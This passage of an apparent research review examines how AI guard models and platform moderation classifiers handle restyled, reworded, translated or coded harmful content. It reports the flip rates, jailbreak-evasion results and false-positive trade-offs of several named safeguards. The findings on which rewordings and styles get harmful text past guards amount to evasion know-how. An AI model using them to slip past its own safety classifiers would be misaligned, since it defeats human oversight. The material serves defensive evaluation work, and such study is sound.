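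Some of the 112 remaining posts may also have been within the platforms' rules. CyberWell classified the posts using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which differs from every platform's policy. CyberWell campaigns for stronger enforcement, so it may be inclined to count a borderline joke as a violation.

CyberWell's relationship with the platforms also makes the removal rates harder to interpret. In a press release about the emoji ruling, CyberWell (2026) describes itself as a trusted partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Meta acts on reports from such partners, so if CyberWell reported the posts in its collection, the removal rates may partly measure how platforms respond to its reports. X, which had the lowest rate, is not among the listed partners, but YouTube is, and its rate was nearly as low.

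Every post in the collection was AI-generated, and CyberWell did not pair the posts with plain statements of the same claims. The audit of Twitch by Shukla and colleagues came closer to this comparison, but it tested chat text, not cartoons. An auditor could find accounts that have published the same accusation as a drawing and in plain words, report both versions on the same day, and record which the platform removes and how quickly. Independent readers would first have to agree that both versions broke the platform's rules.

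## Tests of the classifiers that guard AI models

Guard models are easier to examine than a platform's classifiers because several companies let anyone download their guard models. A researcher can give one the same content in two forms and compare the scores.

### What a guard model reads

A guard model for a chatbot checks either the user's request or the chatbot's answer. When it checks an answer, it often receives the request as well, with an instruction to judge only the answer. Some AI models work as agents, which carry out tasks using software such as email or banking tools. A guard for an agent reads the user's request, the record of what the agent has done so far and its next planned action, then approves or blocks that action.

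Unlike a platform, a guard model usually judges one request, answer or action at a time, without information about the account, and must decide while the user waits. This mostly rules out lenient reviewers and unread queues, two of the reasons a café cartoon might stay up. If harmful text passes a guard model, either the model misjudged it or the policy allowed it.

The guard also has few options in uncertain cases. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) notes that a chatbot can give a neutral answer to a sensitive question, whereas a guard often has to either pass or block it. Giving the guard more context may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges. The models could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their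 existing assumptions.

AI companies also use other safeguards that cover more than one exchange. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, OpenAI reports classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. Separate systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which is closer to a platform's behavioural detection.

### Rewordings that change the verdict

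*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for research on implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered the prompts, reworded each answer several times, and discarded any rewording it judged to have a different meaning. Each guard model then scored all the versions.

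The score is the probability that an answer is safe, so a low score leads to blocking, the reverse of the scores in earlier sections. The threshold is 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos define the label flip rate as the share of original answers for which at least one rewording changes the verdict:

$$\text{label flip} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{some rewording of } a_i \text{ gets a different verdict from } a_i\right].$$

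The researchers calculated the flip rate separately for answers that the guard had first scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or above). Between 36% and 75% of the confidently unsafe answers flipped, depending on the guard, compared with under 1% of the confidently safe ones. The rate ranged from 24% to 83% in the ambiguous group, where a small change in score is enough to flip an answer.

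In these tests, rewording often got a blocked answer through and almost never got an allowed answer blocked. Each answer had several chances to flip, so the measure exaggerates the effect of any one rewording, as Qi and colleagues' did by allowing 50 attempts.

The percentages also suggest that the unsafe group contained very few answers. The lowest rate, 35.71%, could be 5 out of 14, and another, 53.12%, could be 17 out of 32. If the lowest rate does come from 14 answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. The safe group was evidently far larger, since the larger Granite Guardian's rate of 0.06% is impossible with fewer than about 1,500 answers.

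Nobody labelled these answers as harmful or harmless, so some of the few that a guard scored as unsafe may have been harmless. If so, the rewording that changed their score to safe corrected the guard's mistake.

The check that rewordings keep the original meaning is another weakness. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, and report precision of over 90%. Their appendix shows that precision passed 90% only when they limited the count to matches Qwen was at least 98% confident about, which left out more than nine in ten of the genuine matches. Without that confidence requirement, precision was 64% at their chosen level of similarity. Deliberate rewordings probably preserve meaning more often than the pairs in that benchmark do, but even occasional failures matter because a set of rewordings counts if the classifier's verdict flips on just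 one of them. If one accepted rewording in 20 changed the meaning, about 40% of sets of ten would contain at least one that did.

The researchers avoided this problem by using two small sets of sentences that people wrote and checked, one for declining a request and one for agreeing with the user. The larger Llama Guard gave every version of the refusal an average safety score above 0.95. Yet 12 of the 19 rewordings scored more than 0.9 away from the original refusal after at least one prompt. A refusal is harmless however it is phrased, so this is good evidence that the guard occasionally makes very large mistakes. In another example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, possibly because the word "unsafe" misled it.

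### Training a guard to be consistent

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all versions of an answer the same score. The method needs no human labels. The guard scores the $n$ versions, which gives $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and a rule turns these scores into a single target $\hat{p}$. Training then adjusts a small number of added parameters to reduce the average distance from the target:

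$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

The average score is the obvious target and often produced the lowest flip rates, but only by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Some guards no longer rated any answers as confidently unsafe. A low flip rate doesn't show that a guard works, because a guard that passes everything never changes its verdict. The flip rate in *Hatevolution* had the same flaw.

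The rule that worked better converts the scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and checks whether they have a long tail on one side. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is around the 25th percentile, near the less safe majority; if a few look much less safe, it is around the 75th. When the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is about the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

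Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. Their average is 0.33, but the rule sets the target at 0.15. Training then pulls the last version, which the guard would have passed, down towards the others. The target comes entirely from the guard's scores, so if the guard misclassifies most versions of an answer, training pushes it to misclassify the rest.

The label flip rate, averaged over the three score groups and the six guards, fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and fell by 0.1 points for the smaller Granite Guardian. A consistent guard is not necessarily accurate, as both ShieldGemma models were still right only 49% of the time.

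The average flip rate exaggerates the improvement, as the paper's experiment with temperature scaling shows. Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a constant, usually to make an overconfident model less confident. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43. The answer moves from the unsafe group to the ambiguous one, but the guard still blocks it. Temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, yet it lowered the average flip rate from 36% to 21% by moving answers between groups.

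Splitting the answers at 0.5, where the guard makes its decision, avoids this problem:

| Guard | Blocked answers that flipped: before training | After | Allowed answers that flipped: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% | 37% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% | 47% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% | 65% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
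| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% | 34% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 36% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Training lowered the flip rate for blocked answers in all six guards, from 68% to 45% on average, but raised it for allowed answers in five of them. It may also have changed how many answers the guards blocked. For the smaller Llama Guard, the flip rate for blocked answers fell from 79.49% to 36.78%. The simplest fractions that match these rates are 31/39 and 32/87. If those are the actual counts, almost the same number of blocked answers flipped before and after training, and the rate fell because the trained guard blocked more than twice as many answers.

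### Shakespeare, legalese and pirates

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on answers rewritten in Shakespearean English, legalese, an overly dramatic style and pirate talk, four styles that the training had not included. The table gives the label flip rates for the four styles together, before and after training.

| Guard | Unsafe: before | After | Ambiguous: before | After | Safe: before | After |
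|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% | 27% | 91% | 82% | 13% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% | 37% | 84% | 75% | 6% | 10% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27% | 17% | 88% | 78% | 49% | 30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20% | 17% | 69% | 72% | 19% | 27% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% | 25% | 91% | 56% | 12% | 10% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% | 18% | 84% | 56% | 10% | 4% |

Before training, the main effect of the unusual styles, compared with ordinary rewording, was to make guards block more answers that they had first scored as confidently safe. The flip rate for these answers was under 1% with ordinary rewording and between 6% and 49% with the unusual styles. For answers first scored as confidently unsafe, the unusual styles flipped verdicts about as often as ordinary rewording did, and less often for both Granite Guardians.

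Training reduced flips among unsafe answers for all six guards. Among safe answers, it reduced flips for both ShieldGemmas and the smaller Granite Guardian, but both Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian flipped more often. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to unseen styles, but for the three guards that got worse on safe answers, this is true only of unsafe answers.

The increase matters because most answers are safe. Suppose the larger Llama Guard confidently scores 20 of 1,000 answers as unsafe and 980 as safe. At the rates in the table, about 12 unsafe and 63 safe answers would flip before training. After training, about 7 unsafe and 98 safe answers would flip. The guard would be more consistent on answers it scores as unsafe but less consistent overall, with total flips rising from about 75 to 105.

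Some of these flips may also reflect a change of meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the Shakespearean rewrite turns a demand into a question, which may not mean the same thing.

### Restyled answers with human labels

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, checked more carefully whether restyling changed the meaning. They took 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. The four safety classifiers they tested all date from 2024.

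| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, of 50: original | As a story | Safe answers flagged, of 50: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The story style made three of the classifiers miss more harmful answers and flag fewer safe ones, while Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful answers and flagged slightly more safe ones. The news style raised the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 to 12 and hardly affected the others. Bulleted lists had little effect on any of them. With only 50 harmful answers, a change of one or two is not meaningful, but 12 extra misses is a substantial effect.

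Llama Guard 3 8B performed very differently in the two studies. In Pinneri and Louizos' test, its verdict flipped on half of the answers it had confidently scored as unsafe. In Eiras and colleagues' test, it missed only one of 50 harmful stories. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if any of several versions of an answer changed the verdict, while Eiras and colleagues tested one version of each answer in each style. Their harmful answers also came from attempts to make chatbots comply with forbidden requests, and were probably less borderline than Qwen's answers to ToxiGen prompts.

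*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic safety judges, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It reports that adding text around an answer to change only its tone flipped at most about 2% of each language model's correct verdicts on average. The verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard changed no more than they did when it judged the same text twice.

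Local slang remains a problem for guard models that handle other kinds of rewording well. Chu and colleagues collected 18,134 prompts from Taiwanese sources and identified internet slang, political terms and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien as major causes of errors in existing guards. Training Llama Guard 3 on most of these prompts raised its score combining precision and recall by 0.289. The slang prompts weren't paired with versions in plain language, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

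The collection may understate the problem. Perspective and an OpenAI moderation tool first scored the text, and people labelled only a selection of it. The safe examples came from text with low scores, so any harmful slang that both tools missed could have entered the collection as safe.

### Guards for AI agents

Rewording had much less effect in a larger test of agent guards. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 planned actions, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks such as banking and travel booking. Both researchers work for an agent-security company. They changed only the user's request, not the planned action or the agent's record.

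Each of the 58 requests had six English rewordings. One contained typing errors, a person wrote another, and a language model wrote the other four in styles such as terse, casual and politely wordy. A placebo version changed only the spacing, because some models change their verdicts even when the wording stays the same. The model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo.

Net of each guard's placebo rate, English rewording changed no general-purpose model's verdicts by more than 1.4 percentage points. The verdicts of two guards built specifically for agents changed more, by 3.5 points for ShieldAgent and 1.8 for AgentDoG. Tone sometimes affected false positives, but in no consistent direction. Polite, wordy requests made one small model block 4.8 points fewer harmless actions and another block 3.0 points more.

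Translation affected small guards more than rewording did. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average change beyond the placebo rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Nemotron Nano 9B's detection rate for unsafe actions fell 7.4 points when the request was in Amharic, while several mid-sized guards blocked more harmless actions. The effects were also uneven. Translating a harmless request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish raised the share of related actions that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

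Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five systems, including two guard models, detected indirect hate. They found that more capable systems detected it better in nine languages, but detection in Arabic and romanised Hindi stayed near chance.

Rewording or translating the request did not affect the best agent guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, apparently because it did not use the request. Its 3,660 verdicts were the same whether it saw the request in its original wording or no request at all. Agents often restate their task in their own notes, so a strong guard can judge the action from those. The test therefore can't show how well Gemini would handle an unusual style in text it does rely on.

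### Why the two results can both be right

Pinneri and Louizos' highest flip rate was 75% and Demirkiran and Ernstberger's limit for general-purpose guards was 1.4 points, but the two figures measure different things. Counting a flip on any of several rewordings gives a much higher rate for the same guard than counting each rewording separately. For example, if each of six rewordings had an independent 1.4% chance of changing a verdict, at least one would change it for about 8% of actions.

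The choice of answers affects the flip rate even more. Before training, the larger Llama Guard flipped on 59% of the answers it had blocked and 0.5% of those it had allowed. If it had blocked 2% of all the answers, its overall flip rate would have been about 1.7%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger averaged over every action, safe or unsafe, and also subtracted the placebo rate.

The agent study used newer and mostly larger models, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Size alone can't explain it, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 moved by only 0.6 points. A more important difference is that Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text the guard had to judge, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the request and kept the judged action the same.

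In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) also rewrote an agent's planned actions, converting them from a standard format into Python code, shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and ordinary sentences. A program converted the code and commands back and confirmed that every one still described exactly the same action, so changes in meaning cannot affect comparisons that use these versions.

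The error rates of leading general-purpose models changed by no more than 3.4 percentage points across all three forms. On one set of tasks, four of the five guards built for agents blocked 21 to 47 percentage points more of the harmless actions when these were written as shell commands. TS-Guard, for example, newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless actions. It also caught 6.6 points more of the unsafe actions, so the unfamiliar form made it more likely to block both harmless and unsafe actions. The fifth guard, StepGuard, barely changed, but the researchers could not tell why from only five such guards.

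Ordinary sentences, the form closest to a change of style, had the smallest effect. In the seven set-ups that could process them, they changed verdicts by at most 3 points more than the placebo did. The other four guards accept only structured records and rejected the sentences. Code and shell commands change the notation rather than the genre, so the large shifts they caused are weak evidence about jokes or poetry. But those shifts, like the pirate talk results, do show that an unfamiliar form can lead a guard to block harmless material rather than let harmful material through.

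### Whole systems and company reports

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) found that 31 models complied with about 55% of harmful requests written in unusual styles, compared with 3.84% of direct ones. This result measures whole chatbot systems, including each model's own training to refuse, so it can't show how often a separate guard model failed.

Companies often combine several safeguards. For its Astra model, OpenAI describes both training the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. A restyled request might get past one safeguard and be stopped by another, and a tester who sees only the final answer can't tell which one stopped it.

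Companies' reports include some information about their classifiers' thresholds. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cybersecurity abilities, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. A wider margin should also make it harder to evade the classifiers by changing style, but how much harder depends on how much those changes affect the classifiers' scores.

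Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a result by subject rather than by style. An update made the system switch to a less capable model about 85% less often after biology questions. The company describes this as a large reduction in false positives that will help people who ask about symptoms or lab results. Showing the effect of style would require testing the same biology requests in plain and restyled forms, with separate rates for harmful and harmless requests.

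## Tests of defences and their cost

A defence's catch rate means little without its false positive rate, because a platform could stop every restyled violation by blocking everything. Speed and price also matter, because a platform will run a check that is too slow or expensive on only part of its traffic. Few tests report all four measures, and even fewer run plain and restyled versions of the same message with and without the defence.

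### Training on many forms

An obvious remedy for distribution shift is to train the classifier on more forms of text. Anthropic has tested this at length on the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse writes requests and answers on each subject. Software then translates or paraphrases them, or inserts them into known jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a forbidden answer out of a model), sometimes in combination. Each altered version keeps the original's label, so the classifier learns from the same content in many forms. Some of the altered examples are harmless,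 which should discourage the classifier from treating an odd form as a sign of harm.

One classifier checks the request, and another checks Claude's answer as it is written and can stop it. The researchers tested the pair on attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, including 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Claude with both classifiers blocked 95% of those 5,681 attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. Classifiers trained on more kinds of alteration also generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate, which is the most direct evidence that variety itself helps.

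In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions.

The best-known result from this work comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it for prize money, and none of their 113 reports contained even half-detailed answers to all ten target questions. They did not attack the version with few extra refusals.

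### Judging the answer together with the question

In the first system, the second classifier read only Claude's answer, so an answer in metaphor or code could seem harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request, which often explains the code.

This cost about 50% more to run, so the researchers added a cheap first stage. The final version uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores:

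$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

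The cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in protection is less certain because breaches were rare. Attackers found 13 breaches in 695,000 queries against the first system and one in 198,000 queries against the last. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The paper also contrasts its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design. A low overall rate also doesn't show which users are refused. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

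Disguising requests also hurt attackers by making the model less accurate. Two of their methods cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. Someone who wants weapons instructions needs the details to be right, so the trade-off between hiding a message and conveying it favours the defender. A hateful joke doesn't need that accuracy, so Anthropic's results may not carry over to insults or propaganda, and neither paper tests whether they do. The results also depend on future disguises resembling the ones in training. Experts working outside the prize scheme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found general ways past the third system in the table.

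Consistency training teaches a guard model to give rewordings of a text the same score. It is similar to this method and takes fewer resources, but it can lead the model to give every rewording the same wrong score.

### Rewriting a post before scoring it

A platform can also leave the classifier alone and simplify what goes into it. In the earlier notation, a rewriting program $r$ should turn a message with content $c$ and style $s$ into the same content in a plain style $s_0$:

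$$r(g(c, s)) = g(c, s_0).$$

If $r$ changes $c$, the classifier ends up judging a message that nobody posted.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxic posts among fans of otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women), proposes such a layer. It would recognise community slang and undo substitutions based on sound or appearance before an ordinary classifier scored the post. The paper says this could substantially reduce the 19.8% of toxic material that detection misses on the Chinese platform Weibo, but it does not report a measured reduction.

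By its own figures, substitutions by sound or appearance account for 5% of toxic passages on Weibo, and community slang and memes for 26%. If detection missed every kind of toxic passage equally often, perfectly undoing the substitutions would recover about one of the 19.8 points, and perfectly decoding the slang about five. The true gains could be larger, since disguised passages are probably easier to miss. Still, the changes a program can reverse mechanically seem to be the smaller part of the problem.

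The closest thing to a direct test is Wan and colleagues' experiment on Chinese reviews, in which decoding the text helped three of five models guess the star rating. The researchers supplied the correct meanings, which a platform's program would have to work out itself.

Automatic rewriting also introduces errors. For *BELLS-O*, an independent comparison of 33 guard systems, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) paraphrased machine-written test items to remove traces of the model that wrote them. Paraphrasing sometimes changed the exact meaning of harmful answers, and it removed hedges, which made some answers more harmful. That is tolerable in a benchmark of harmful text, but on a platform, losing "I'm joking" or "they claim that" could turn a permitted post into a violation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) concerns the related danger that a language model will replace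 a dialect with standard English without flagging the change.

The method is weakest when a post's meaning depends on its form. To put a mock award for the café's soup into plain words, the rewriting program must first determine whether the praise is sincere. With a reclaimed slur, it must determine whether the word is an insult or a term of affection. The program therefore makes the judgement that the classifier was supposed to make, and its rewrite removes the evidence for that judgement. Scoring the original as well would preserve the evidence, but flagging a post when either version scores high can produce more false positives. If each version of a permitted post has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the combined rate could reach 2%.

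### Models that read the policy

A model that reads a written policy can, in principle, recognise a new code after one sentence is added to the policy. OpenAI says it can update policies this way faster than it could retrain a classifier, and that it often starts a new product with strict rules and adjusts them later. The approach uses a lot of computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total.

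Measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%, slightly ahead of the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%. The scores are low because an item counted as right only if the model judged it correctly under every one of several policies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but with five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. On two public test sets with a single verdict per item, both models scored between 79% and 83% on a combined measure of precision and recall.

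Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, compared newer models on four English hate-speech collections, giving each model the definition that came with the collection. Jev is a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers, and CoPE is a small open model trained to apply policies. The scores are macro-F1, and the times and prices are for HateCheck.

| Model | Texts written to fool classifiers | HateCheck | Twitter and Gab posts | YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments | Median time | Price per 1,000 texts |
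|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.4 s | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.8 s | $0.12 |
| Jev | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.3 s | $0.03 |
| CoPE | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 | Not compared | Run locally |

The models did well on statements that researchers had written for testing and much less well on posts from real platforms. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts from Twitter and Gab, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. The set contained 594 hateful posts and 1,330 others, so the model flagged about 44% of the others. Many of those were offensive but not hateful under the collection's labels.

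Paschalides and colleagues ran seven models, including CoPE, with and without each collection's definition in the policy text. In the 28 comparisons, the definition significantly improved agreement with the human labels eight times, worsened it eight times and made no clear difference 12 times. In the six set-ups of fixed-answer models, adding the definition changed between 3% and 28% of verdicts. Some of the apparent losses may be due to annotators, who don't always follow a collection's stated definition. Even so, a platform that adds a sentence about a new code can't assume that the verdicts will improve.

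Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained their model, CoPE, on contradictory policies, so that the same text violated one and was acceptable under another. The model could then succeed only by reading the policy. It scored 91% on their hate-speech test, against 87% for the older GPT-4o, and takes less than 0.2 seconds per item. But the method needs policies that different readers apply in nearly the same way. The researchers also deliberately left out any rule that required guessing an author's intentions, although recognising irony and satire often depends on doing so.

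Price is less of an obstacle than it was. CloudPrice's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller OpenAI model at $0.075 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $0.30 per million written. If a policy and post together take 1,600 tokens and the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it costs about $0.21 to check 1,000 posts, or $210,000 to check a billion. The larger version needs one H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

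A model can also fail to give any verdict. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark with changing rules, reports that gpt-oss-20b without the safeguard training failed to return a usable answer on over 90% of items in preliminary runs, mostly because its own safety training stopped it. The larger gpt-oss-120b had the same problem, yet in Waibl and colleagues' comparison it caught 93.5% of harmful requests with 0.3% false positives. Different prompts may explain the gap. Waibl and colleagues also excluded responses without a verdict, but a platform would still have to decide what to do with those posts.

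### Keeping lists of codes current

Word lists are fast, cheap and easy to inspect, but they go out of date. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* suggests a weekly routine for updating them. Software finds new words that have become frequent in a community, a language model judges from context whether each is toxic, and people review the candidates. The researchers' first list had about 320 Chinese and 85 English terms that standard lists lacked, which is good evidence that general lists miss a community's own vocabulary. Showing that the weekly routine works would require comparing an updated list with an unchanged one over several months.

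User reports can supply candidates too, but readers who enjoy a coded insult won't report it, and outsiders may not notice it. Reports also achieve little if reviewers don't recognise the code, as with the Croatian cartoon that users reported 397 times.

Popularity is an uncertain guide to which coded terms matter most. On Weibo, toxic posts with disguised wording drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for openly toxic ones, and one paper concludes from this that moderation misses the most visible material. But the disguised posts may have drawn more comments because they stayed up longer, or because people invent more slang in busy discussions.

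A filter that learns a code word catches everyone who uses it, and its precision falls over time. Suppose 1,000 posts a week contain the word, half of them abusive and half from people discussing abuse. Once the platform blocks the word, most abusers switch to another, and only 50 abusive posts a week remain. The people discussing abuse may not know about the block and carry on as before, in which case the filter's precision on that word drops from 50% to 9%, even though the filter hasn't changed. Upkeep therefore has to include taking words off the list. User reports won't prompt these removals, because people whose posts are wrongly blocked have to appeal instead.

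### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Moderation can penalise a way of speaking. Sabadin and colleagues recount a classic 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of other people's harmless posts could wrongly flag 10% of those written in the dialect. The difference came partly from the human labels used in training. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

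*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found the same problem in toxic-bert, an older model that is still widely used. On average, the model scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for identity hate. These averages don't give the false positive rate, which also depends on the threshold for flagging a post. If typical harmless posts scored 0.20 in standard English and 0.36 in the dialect, a threshold of 0.50 would pass both, but a threshold of 0.30 would flag only the dialect post. Lowering the threshold to catch restyled abuse can therefore add false positives that fall mostly on one group. These figures don't show how the leading models of 2026 treat the dialect.

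Chance and Chang measured how closely moderation systems agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs, and nearly all scored below zero for the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its makers built it to judge requests to a chatbot rather than standalone posts. Most of the systems date from 2024.

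When the researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the system's score for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the system had mostly become more lenient, as its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

A classifier may have no agreed answer to learn. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the study that produced these posts, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 members of the affected communities label them. On a similar scale, agreement among the annotators was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The annotators were few and untrained, and most posts came with little context. Still, hiring moderators from a community won't by itself settle what the community accepts. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores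 were closer to the annotators' judgements when the annotators imagined that the author was an outsider.

Current models look much better on counter-speech, which quotes or describes hatred in order to oppose it. HateCheck includes such statements, along with reclaimed slurs, among its 1,165 harmless items. GPT-6 Sol's score of 0.976 implies about 75 mistakes on all 3,728 items. Even if every mistake were a false positive, the model would have flagged only about 6% of the harmless items. But the mistakes could be concentrated in one or two kinds of statement, and the definition given to the model included an instruction to allow counter-speech. The test has also been public for years, so it may have been in the model's training data. Counter-speech on real platforms is also less tidy than the test items.

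Moderation systems can block a harmless message just because its form is unusual. Waibl and colleagues put ordinary requests into the forms that jailbreaks use. Detectors built to catch jailbreaks flagged a median of 50% of them, and general-purpose language models flagged 14%. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, 95%, but also flagged 82% of the harmless requests. Newer models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14% of the harmless requests, down from 26% for Sonnet 4.5, and caught about the same share of attacks. Social media platforms wrongly remove satire for a similar reason, when they give more weight to a post's form or subject than to its point.

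False positives alone are a poor measure of fairness. Sabadin and colleagues point out that a system that can barely interpret a language may flag almost nothing in it, and so appear to treat its speakers most fairly while leaving them unprotected. Raising the threshold for a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers, who are themselves targets of abuse.

### What platforms can add and guard models can't

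A platform can correct a mistake later, by taking down a coded post the next day or restoring a joke on appeal. It can also look for coordinated accounts by their behaviour.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) suggests that human review remains necessary. In every language studied, full automation would have either removed large amounts of permitted speech or missed a substantial share of hate speech. When the researchers evaluated GPT-5.1, an average of 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but attacked no protected group, which a reviewer could have noticed. The paper therefore recommends using scores to decide what people review first, but this again leaves well-disguised posts low in the queue. At the staffing levels that platforms reported, moderation meaningfully reduced exposure to hate speech in English, French and German,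 but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated.

A guard model has to block a harmful answer before the user reads it, because nobody can take it back afterwards. During the prize scheme for attacks on Anthropic's prototype, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens even after the classifier had flagged an answer.

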